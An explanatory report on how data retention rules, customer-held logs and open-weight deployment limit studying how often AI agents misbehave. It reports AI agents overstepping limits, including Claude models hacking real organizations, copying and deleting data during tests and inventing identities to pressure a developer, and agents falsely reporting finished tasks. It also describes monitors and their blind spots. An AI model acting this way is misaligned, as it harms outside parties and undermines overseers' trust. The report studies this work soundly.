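A company that lets an agent work on private code or customers' records may insist that the model's provider keep no copy of the work. Anthropic offers eligible business customers this promise, called zero data retention, for most Claude models. In June 2026, it withdrew the option for Fable and Mythos, its most capable class of models, because it wanted to detect attacks spread across many requests. Businesses objected, and by November Anthropic had released an early version of a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

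Both the June rule and its replacement preserve evidence that zero data retention would destroy. But Anthropic designed them mainly to catch misuse, and neither clearly permits researchers to count ordinary failures, such as Claude falsely reporting that it finished a task.

### Training, storing and checking

A provider can promise not to train on a customer's data, not to store it, or not to check it while the model is running. A customer can easily have one of these promises without the others, though people often treat them as one.

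Suppose a hospital drafts discharge letters with a model through OpenAI's API. Under its API data policy, OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. If the hospital gets zero data retention (ZDR), its letters stay out of those logs, but automated safety systems still evaluate each exchange, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains.

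Storage matters most for a prevalence study because a live check can only look for what its designers had in mind. A check designed before GPT-5.1 would probably have missed calculator hacking, and under zero data retention researchers couldn't go back to look for it.

### Who gets zero retention, and what the provider may still keep

OpenAI offers ZDR to approved API customers, who can apply it to a whole organization or a single project. Anthropic's version is available to customers who use its API, Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, or Claude through a cloud reseller, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It doesn't cover consumer plans, or ordinary chat and Cowork on Enterprise plans, where Anthropic keeps records under its standard terms.

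The missing traffic therefore comes mostly from coding agents and from software that companies build themselves. For example, an agent may change a payroll database through the API without leaving a record, even though Claude Enterprise keeps a record of an employee's question about the holiday policy.

A ZDR customer can still leave some traces at OpenAI:

- OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for manual review.
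- To save computing time, it may hold an encrypted, processed form of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours.
- Some features need storage to work and aren't eligible for ZDR. They include uploaded files, batch jobs and the Agents endpoint (an endpoint is an address in the API for one type of request), and they may keep data until the customer deletes it.

Because of the last exception, two companies with the same ZDR setting can leave very different records. OpenAI keeps almost nothing from a company that runs its agent on its own servers and sends only eligible requests, while it may have stored much of the work of a company that builds its agent on the Agents endpoint. But OpenAI stores this material so that the product can function, and the customer hasn't agreed to have it studied.

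ZDR may also make the remaining API logs less international. To have OpenAI store its data outside the United States, a customer generally needs approval for ZDR or for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps content out of the abuse logs but lets other features store data as needed. For storage in Europe, the customer can instead use one of two newer arrangements that allow some retention. A prevalence study based on the ordinary abuse logs would therefore miss most organizations that must keep their data in Japan or India, for example, whatever they use the model for.

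OpenAI reserves the right to override these settings by making a model ineligible for a particular customer's ZDR after written notice. Under one such arrangement, Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Those records could help explain an incident, but a collection of flagged conversations can't show how common such incidents are.

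### Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Buying the same Claude model through a cloud company can change who holds the records. Under the June rule, Anthropic handles the retained data of customers on Claude Platform on AWS, as it does for direct API customers. Data from Amazon Bedrock, another Amazon service that offers Claude, stays in Amazon's cloud, and data from Google's Agent Platform stays in Google's. Microsoft's customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription.

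So "Claude through Amazon" can refer to traffic that Anthropic holds or to traffic that it doesn't. To study the Bedrock records, Anthropic would presumably need Amazon to run the analysis or grant access, and the customer might also have to agree.

The same split affects Claude Code. When a team connects it to Claude through Bedrock or Google, the cloud account's retention setting applies, and any retained data stays with the cloud company. Anthropic may therefore be able to follow a subscriber's whole Claude Code session but have no record of a bank's session run through one of these clouds.

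### The 30-day rule

Anthropic was considering changes to data retention before it released the new models. In April 2026, it announced that it had finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for both, on every platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned business clients that this requirement overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out. They could keep zero retention only by continuing to use other Claude models.

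#### Why Anthropic wanted records

The technical argument was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that doesn't store the prompts it checks can evaluate only one suspicious version at a time. With a month of records, software can detect that the same account has sent 400 of them.

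Stolen credentials create a similar problem. If a thief uses a company's API key, each request may look like one an employee could have sent, and only a change in the usual pattern of use reveals the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions agents that act destructively on their own, which is closer to what prevalence researchers want to study.

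This is a good case for keeping records, but not for choosing 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued only for storage over a "meaningful period of time". An attacker who spread an operation over three months could still keep most of it out of any one 30-day window.

By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system logged every access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

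#### Why customers objected

For many companies, the main obstacle was having Anthropic hold the data at all. A bank that stores client information with a new supplier may have to notify its clients, change contracts and check that the supplier's storage meets the bank's internal rules. Firms in regulated industries also face limits on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Many of them accepted that a person should review suspicious activity but wanted one of their own trained employees to do it.

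Stored data can also end up in court. In *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data.

Some organizations avoided the new models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged the commercial risk in its August risk report, and Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes its prediction that the data retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

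#### Complete records of an incomplete group

These refusals affect coverage because they changed who used Fable. Suppose 100 companies want to use it, and 30 normally insist on ZDR. If 10 of the 30 accept the rule and 20 stay with another model, Anthropic and the cloud companies hold records of all business use of Fable, but only from 80 companies. The missing 20 probably include many that handle the most sensitive material.

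Mandatory logging records only the customers who stay, so it can't show how the model would behave for those who leave. A study in July could therefore cover all of Fable's actual use and still be a poor guide to its use in December, if banks and hospitals had found acceptable terms by then.

The rule also made Claude models harder to compare. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic chose not to extend the requirement to its latest Opus model. A customer with ZDR could leave a month of records when it used Fable and none when it used Opus. If researchers found more misbehavior in Fable's retained traffic, they would have to consider whether Opus looked better only because its retained traffic lacked the hardest work from companies with ZDR.

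### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's change of policy

On August 19, OpenAI announced it would continue to offer ZDR on its most advanced models. It accepted the argument that some risks appear only across several interactions, and gave the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Its answer was Private Safety Processing, which compares related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

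In the ZDR version, the content stays in storage the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns in it, and if they find a risk, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity level. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate with its own records. It can also share content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a block on its account.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI was willing to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia also notes that no system can recognize behavior over time without remembering something about it.

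Anthropic moved toward the same design on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under EFS, Anthropic would still require a record for monitoring, but the customer could store it. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ordinary ZDR.

Anthropic's *Covered Models*, in a version from late November, still lists 30-day retention as the default for all Fable and Mythos models, including the 5.2 versions designated on November 9. Willing's headline therefore overstates the change by describing it as dropping the retention requirement. The temporary ZDR option covers only Fable and only eligible customers' internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their own customers. A bank might get ZDR for its analysts' research assistant but not for the chatbot on its public website.

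#### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta on November 23. Reports on the beta describe roughly this process:

1. The customer's software sends a request to Claude, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as usual.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
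3. Monitoring software scans the stored records from time to time for patterns across requests. Metz reports that these scans take 15 minutes and that customers must keep the records for 30 days.
4. If the software finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. This lists such things as the type of harm and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and other metadata but can't open the conversations.

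Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) says the software, which looks for human attackers, can also help identify agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the documentation describes a protected format for the stored records that the customer's own team can't read directly. To find out what happened in a flagged transcript, the team would probably have to match the transcript's ID to the customer's own separate logs. A customer without good logs might know that something went wrong in a particular transcript but be unable to reconstruct it.

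On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard route for sending prompts, but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions in Claude Managed Agents. It doesn't yet cover Microsoft Foundry. Companies have to show that they are eligible, and according to the application form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, applying doesn't guarantee access.

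EFS customers can separately turn on storage in their own account, control of the encryption keys and fully automated review. Who holds the records and who may read them could therefore vary even among EFS customers.

#### What the systems can still read

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. When the comparison appeared in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

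*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and is running a closed test of a second system, Private Inference. The second system is stricter because it processes requests inside isolated hardware, so OpenAI can't see them even while the model is working. This could remove the live check as well as the stored record, unless the safety software runs inside the same hardware.

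### What researchers could study under each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | What a prevalence researcher would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Only the customer, if it keeps logs | The customer's logs, or a count made while the model is working |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's platform | Permission to sample conversations that nothing has flagged |
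| EFS with customer storage | The customer, in a protected format | The customer's agreement and software that can read the format |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's agreement and a way to run a judge on its records |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, encrypted | Permission to use an automated judge for research |

The 30-day rule comes closest to giving Anthropic's own researchers a usable sample, because the company holds direct customers' conversations. Anthropic said it would not train on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. Measuring how often Claude deceives its customers is arguably safety work. That argument is fairly strong when an agent deletes a company's files without permission, but weaker when it invents a citation in a marketing report.

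Still, Anthropic explained the retention rule to customers mostly in terms of attacks and misuse, and human reviewers normally need a specific reason to open a conversation. A law firm that accepted retention on those terms might be justifiably surprised to find its conversations used in a study of everyday dishonesty. Anthropic could avoid the dispute by asking permission, but the study would then leave out customers who refuse.

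Thirty days is also a short time for research. If the staff needed two weeks to define a new failure and test a judge for it, about half of the records that existed when they noticed the failure would already have been deleted.

Researchers would also have to check which model wrote each reply. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can send the question to Opus 4.8 instead. Forrester reports Anthropic's estimate that this happens in under 5% of sessions. The share could be much larger in security work, where a record of "Fable use" might consist partly of Opus 4.8's answers.

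#### Records in the customer's storage

Anthropic's study of API traffic was limited because the judge couldn't connect separate requests. EFS could solve this problem, since software that compares a month of requests from the same company could, in principle, match an instruction in one request with its violation in another.

These records may become some of the best available on high-stakes agentic work, but they are stored in many cloud accounts under separate keys, which makes them hard for researchers to access. Abdullahi also writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that customer data in EFS is only for automated safety monitoring. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company operates the safeguards, so researchers would need its cooperation too.

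Anthropic could get around this by giving every participating company the same definition of a false completion report and running the same judge inside each company's storage. Each company would return only the number of affected sessions and the total number of sessions, such as 240 out of 80,000. Researchers could combine these counts without any conversation leaving the company.

Such a study would still depend on volunteers. A company that had suffered an embarrassing failure might refuse to take part, while one with careful engineers and strict permissions might gladly share its results. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking companies to agree before anyone knows the results, and by publishing how many refused. They would also need a rule for reporting on small groups, because a rate for "large US banks that use Claude for payments" might reveal a lot about one bank.

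Another possibility is OpenAI's Private Retention, under which OpenAI keeps a customer's content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. For some types of request, OpenAI may retain both flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. A sample is much more useful than flags for measuring prevalence if OpenAI draws it at random or records each request's chance of selection. An automated judge could then estimate a misbehavior rate, but no person could read the cases to check the judge's work.

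### Live monitoring and what it leaves behind

A provider can still observe ZDR traffic. OpenAI's developer documentation shows that its system for detecting misaligned agents while they work can raise alerts about ZDR requests.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when the consequences could be serious, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system reviews the model's reasoning and actions, and in some cases can stop the conversation. The behavior it checks for is much closer to high-stakes agentic misbehavior than most categories in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT are.

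Suppose a company with ZDR asks an agent to archive invoices from 2019, and the agent starts deleting them instead. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so it may flag the problem only after the agent has deleted some of the files. If the monitor blocks the next request, the company's software receives an error. If the company has set up alerts, it also receives an ID for looking up the alert.

OpenAI's alert may include a category of concern and the IDs of the affected request and response, but no transcript. For zero data retention requests, even the category can be missing. OpenAI advises customers to preserve their own tool calls and application records, and warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

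A researcher who arrived a month later might therefore learn that an alert occurred on November 12 but not that it involved invoices. The researcher could ask to see the company's own logs if it had kept any. Otherwise, the only evidence would be the missing files and the staff's memories.

Even a complete list of alerts wouldn't give the prevalence of misalignment. OpenAI cautions that an alert doesn't prove the agent disobeyed and that the monitor can miss real problems. Coverage also varies with how the customer's software makes its requests, so a project with no alerts may have a well-behaved agent or may be sending requests the monitor doesn't check.

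Suppose the monitor flags 200 of a million sessions and half of the flags are correct, which makes 100 real cases. If the monitor catches 80% of real cases, the true number is 125. If it catches 25%, the true number is 400. Someone has to examine unflagged sessions to find out which is closer, and under zero data retention those are no longer available.

OpenAI could have a second, slower and more thorough model judge a random sample of ZDR sessions while they are in progress and save only its verdict, the monitor's verdict and the type of task. This would give an estimate of prevalence without keeping any prompts. But researchers would have to choose the definitions in advance, and if the judge misapplied one, nobody could rerun the study on the same conversations. Customers might also think that even this uses their data in a way they had not agreed to.

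### The unpublished share of traffic under zero retention

Neither company's retention documentation gives the share of its traffic under ZDR, and neither do the news reports about the dispute. A researcher would need that share first to work out how far ZDR could distort a published misbehavior rate.

The best, though weak, evidence of ZDR use is the list of companies that helped design EFS. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. This shows strong demand for tighter control of data in high-stakes industries. But Help Net Security rightly describes the group as large buyers who selected themselves, and it includes advisers that may not have had ZDR.

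The number of customers with ZDR would be a poor substitute for ZDR's share of traffic. A bank with one account might run thousands of agents overnight, while hundreds of small firms with ZDR might each send a few requests a day. The share would also depend on whether Anthropic counted requests, sessions or consequential actions, and a company-wide figure could hide large differences between models. For a study of high-stakes use, the most informative figure would be the share of consequential actions taken under ZDR. A provider that keeps no content could measure this only by classifying actions as they happen.

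Whatever the share is, it has probably changed several times since June. A bank that used Fable in July had to let Anthropic retain its sessions for 30 days. From September, it might have qualified for temporary ZDR, which would have left no stored conversations, and since late November it may have been able to keep the records itself. If Fable's measured misbehavior rate fell between July and October, researchers would need to check whether the model had improved or the bank's sessions had dropped out of the sample.

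## Open-weight models run by third parties

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually has no contract with the people who run the model and no monitoring software that scans their records, and it may never learn who they are. By contrast, when Anthropic lets a bank keep its own records, it still has a contract with the bank and software that scans those records.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once people download a model's weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe how they use, change or redistribute the model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 through its API before it published the weights, so it may have logs of that use, but they would cover only one of the many places where GLM-5.3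 can now run.

### Who could have the logs

- **Local use.** Someone runs the model on their own computer. Any log is on that machine.
- **Private company servers.** A company runs the model for its own staff or products. It may keep detailed records of what its agents do, but it has little reason to show them to anyone.
- **Commercial hosts.** Firms such as Together AI and Groq run open-weight models and sell access to them. Each one receives only its own customers' requests and has its own rules on keeping them.
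- **Routing services.** A service such as OpenRouter gives customers one connection to hundreds of models and passes each request to a host. It handles traffic for many models, but only from customers who choose to go through it.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 90 hosts on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. At least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models. A researcher would need every host's agreement to collect all the commercial logs for one of these models, and those logs would still exclude local use and private servers.

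Even a single job can be spread over several hosts, because OpenRouter can choose a host for each request by price or speed.

Developers of closed models also cannot observe some traffic when they sell through cloud companies, but they can set conditions on those sales, as Anthropic did with its 30-day rule.

### OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of this traffic. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text in which providers measure and bill usage, and focuses on the 13 months to November 2025. For each request, the researchers had the time, the model, the host, the number of tokens and whether the model called a tool, but not the prompt or the reply.

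OpenRouter itself sorted a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts by topic. The sample included only users who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. OpenRouter ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt through a Google text classifier, which assigned labels such as programming or roleplaying games. The researchers dropped labels with a confidence score below 0.5. The topic data begin only in May 2025.

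A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens of English. By late 2025 the average prompt had over 6,000 tokens, and programming prompts often had more than 20,000. If the request came from an agent, the classifier may have read only the start of the agent's standing instructions. It could correctly label the request as programming but miss a later part about deleting a database.

No field in the data marks a request as agentic, so the researchers relied on indirect signs:

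- Reasoning models' share of tokens rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half.
- A growing share of tokens came from requests that ended in a tool call.
- The average length of a prompt and reply together rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025.
- Programming, which involves especially long prompts, grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50%.

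Together, these four signs make it very likely that agentic use grew, but they don't show how much of it there was. People also use reasoning models for non-agentic tasks such as riddles, and a prompt may be long only because someone pasted in a novel. Tool calls are the best of the four, though looking up the weather and transferring money each count as one call.

One team found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025 and about 27% on average over the year. Demirer and colleagues, who collected OpenRouter's public figures, found that the share stayed below 30% and fell after August. The two teams' counts differ slightly even though they cover the same platform, possibly because the teams classified some models differently.

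#### What the study leaves out

Aubakirova and colleagues say that their data don't cover enterprise use, locally hosted models or closed internal systems. These gaps fit poorly with their description of OpenRouter as a representative lens on large-scale use. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers and disproportionately young startups.

JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), a French analysis of OpenRouter's data, notes that OpenAI never ranked first there in the previous 12 months, probably because its customers mostly use its own API. Leaving out those customers makes the open-weight share look too high, while leaving out companies that run models on their own servers makes it look too low. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small open-weight models were losing share on OpenRouter, but people often run small models themselves,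 so total use of these models may have grown.

#### Usage without behavior

The study contains no misbehavior rate, and nobody could calculate one from its records. An agent that lied about a job and one that did it properly could leave the same metadata, such as the model's name, token counts and a tool call.

OpenRouter could extend its classification system to label misbehavior for users who agree, but a judge would have to read far more than 1,000 characters.

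### Open-weight use in 2026

OpenRouter has grown so quickly that the study already covers only a small part of its history. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, up from about 7 trillion in a similar week a year earlier. At the new rate, the platform processes 100 trillion tokens in less than three and a half days.

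Open-weight models account for much of this growth. Axios reported in July 2026 that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). The investor Tunguz calculated in 2026 that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens from models he could classify as open or closed.

Other measures produce quite different figures. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a competing service, open-weight models rose from 13% of tokens in April to 56% in August but accounted for only 14% of August's spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue.

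Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of tasks. If an open-weight agent uses 2 million tokens on one coding job while a closed model answers 1,000 questions using 2,000 tokens each, each model accounts for half of the tokens, but the open-weight model did one of the 1,001 tasks. None of these services publishes open-weight models' share of sessions.

The work done with open-weight models also seems to be changing. In the 2025 study, roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming 15–20%. Business Standard (2026), reporting on Mozilla's research, says that open models now handle a disproportionate share of token-heavy work such as coding assistants and autonomous agents. An OpenRouter executive quoted in the Russian-language ITC.ua report *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026) says American companies use Chinese open-weight models disproportionately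 in agentic workflows. If these accounts are right, no one has complete logs for a growing part of agentic use.

### Why a developer's own rate may not hold elsewhere

A developer could measure misbehavior on its own service and publish the result with the weights. That result would apply to the original model running in the developer's software, and third-party deployments can differ from that in several ways.

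Many companies fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own examples. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. A company might fine-tune a model on its insurance terms and accidentally make it more likely to carry out a dangerous request.

Some people deliberately remove the safeguards from open-weight models and share the modified versions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes an account that had published 936 compressed versions of such models before it was removed from Hugging Face. Copies still circulate. Anyone estimating a misbehavior rate for "the model" therefore has to decide whether to include these versions in the target population. Including them makes sense for a study of all harm that follows from a release, but not for a company that plans to run the original weights.

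The same weights can also behave differently with a different system prompt (the product developer's standing instructions to the model) or different tools. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how AI providers disclose changes, notes that outsiders often can't see system prompts even on developers' own APIs.

Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same open-weight model sometimes offer different context windows, which limit how much text the model can take in at once. With a shorter window, an agent's software may have to drop earlier messages, such as an instruction never to touch a certain folder.

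Old versions of open-weight models can stay in use for years. The developer of a closed model can fix it for everyone by updating the service, but each company running an open-weight model has to install the corrected version itself. The measured rate of a problem could therefore fall on the developer's own service while staying the same on private servers.

Third-party deployments can be safer or less safe than the developer's own. Some are probably safer, for example where a company has trained the model for one narrow job.

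### Indirect evidence

#### Download counts

Downloads give a rough idea of interest in a model and its modified versions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that distribution channels could help track the impact of open models when their developers can't. But a downloaded copy may go unused or serve a million customers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found relatively little about how people use models on the models' own pages, and more in information about the applications built on them. Neither download counts nor lists of applications can show how often a model misbehaves.

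#### Surveys

Surveys can reach private deployments that routing services miss. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Among users of open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. About 40% of all respondents therefore ran open models in production, slightly fewer than the roughly 45% who ran closed ones.

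These figures estimate how many developers use open models, not how much they use them. A survey could also ask about failures, but the answers would cover only those that people noticed, remembered and were willing to admit.

#### Public incident reports

An incident report can prove that a failure happened outside a laboratory and may explain how. If the reports are accurate and describe separate events, the number of reports is the minimum number of failures. Calculating a minimum rate requires knowing how much people used the model. For example, 20 reported deletions would mean at least one per 50,000 sessions if there were a million sessions, but at least one per 50 million if there were a billion.

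The public may not learn which model was involved, since a company can sell an open-weight model under its own product's name. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermarks that developers can embed in a model's weights, which could help investigators identify the model. Tse and colleagues recommend sharing warnings across the industry and watching for misuse of similar closed models, but say these indirect signals don't close the visibility gap.

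#### Tests of the same weights

Researchers can run an open-weight model on public prompts, as OpenAI did with its own models on WildChat prompts. Unlike researchers testing closed models, they can keep the exact version of the model, read whatever reasoning it writes, and repeat the test after changing only the system prompt or the training.

Researchers can also calculate some very small probabilities directly, without sampling the model millions of times. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight models partly by the ability to obtain the full probability distribution for any input. The probability of a particular command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a four-token deletion command has token probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the model will write it once in 10 million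 attempts on average.

This works for an exact command after an exact piece of text. It is much less useful for lies, which a model can word in many different ways. If the model reasons before it acts, the probability also depends on its written reasoning, so the researcher has to average over many attempts.

Tests like these can estimate how a known version behaves in a known setup, but not how many companies use that setup. Surveys could help estimate that. For example, if tests found misbehavior in 0.1% of sessions with the original weights and 0.5% with fine-tuned ones, and a survey found that 30% of sessions used fine-tuned weights, the combined rate would be 0.22%. In practice, a survey would more likely give the share of companies that fine-tune than the share of sessions that use fine-tuned weights, and the public test prompts might look nothing like those companies' work.

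## Incidents found in test traffic, and a search that missed transcripts

The developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs of what went wrong, but in several of the worst agent incidents disclosed in 2026, the developer already had the logs because the agents were taking part in tests or training runs. Studies of customer traffic don't sample those logs. Anthropic, for example, runs its evaluations on infrastructure separate from customer data, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

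In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
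- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task.

Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment, built by an outside firm, left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its products.

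### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic searched for such incidents because of one at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in it on July 21. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23 and had identified three incidents by July 24. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything.

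This first search covered 141,006 transcripts (records of single test runs), according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. They came from the cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To get results quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent do much of the searching.

The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. When they searched that set, they found the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

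The search missed the January transcript because of undercoverage. By Anthropic's account, the transcript was not among the original 141,000, so no judge had wrongly cleared it and reading that set more carefully would not have helped. The omission was easy to make because the list depended on knowing which tests could reach the internet, and the models in these tests should not have had access.

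For the third search, Anthropic deliberately included far more transcripts than it expected to need, roughly 481 million. They came from its Frontier Red Team (the staff who test models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the logs of helper agents, and other sources. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

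Finding all four incidents again is a useful but weak check on the method. A search that catches 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew by then what these incidents looked like, and all four came from tests built by the same firm.

The first stage also limits the result, because Claude reviewed only transcripts with signs of internet access. The search could have missed an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal server, since its transcript might contain no such sign.

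#### Test records held elsewhere

At least one serious Claude incident seems to have been outside even the widest search. In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the best-documented case, it invented identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code.

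Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was not a fifth case of the same configuration error. But Anthropic later called the deception more severe than anything it had seen in its internal evaluations. The scan of 481 million transcripts presumably missed the incident because AISI held the records.

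Other testers have to search their own test traffic. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

#### METR's investigation

Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to allow employees to share confidential information. This should let METR check whether other transcripts are missing, which a reader of Anthropic's assessment can't do.

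The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this covered the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

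### Why four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a deployment rate

An incident count includes only events that someone found and considered serious enough to report. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one per 120 million, but this ratio doesn't show that such events are that rare. To measure prevalence, researchers also need a defined behavior, a consistent unit, and a sample from the population they want to describe.

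The published figures give wildly different rates depending on the denominator:

| What happened | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | 481 million transcripts in the widest search | 1 in 120 million |
| The first three of those incidents | 141,006 transcripts in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| Unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | 43 runs | 21% |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation of such a test | 150 runs | 82% |

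None of these figures is a rate for customer traffic. The lowest is low partly because many of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. If Anthropic had added 481 million transcripts of models solving algebra problems, the rate would have halved, even though the models were no safer.

The unit of counting is also inconsistent. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs against the same target, so the four incidents amount to seven runs, or one run per 69 million transcripts. Each of those runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas a helper agent's log may cover a few minutes of a larger job.

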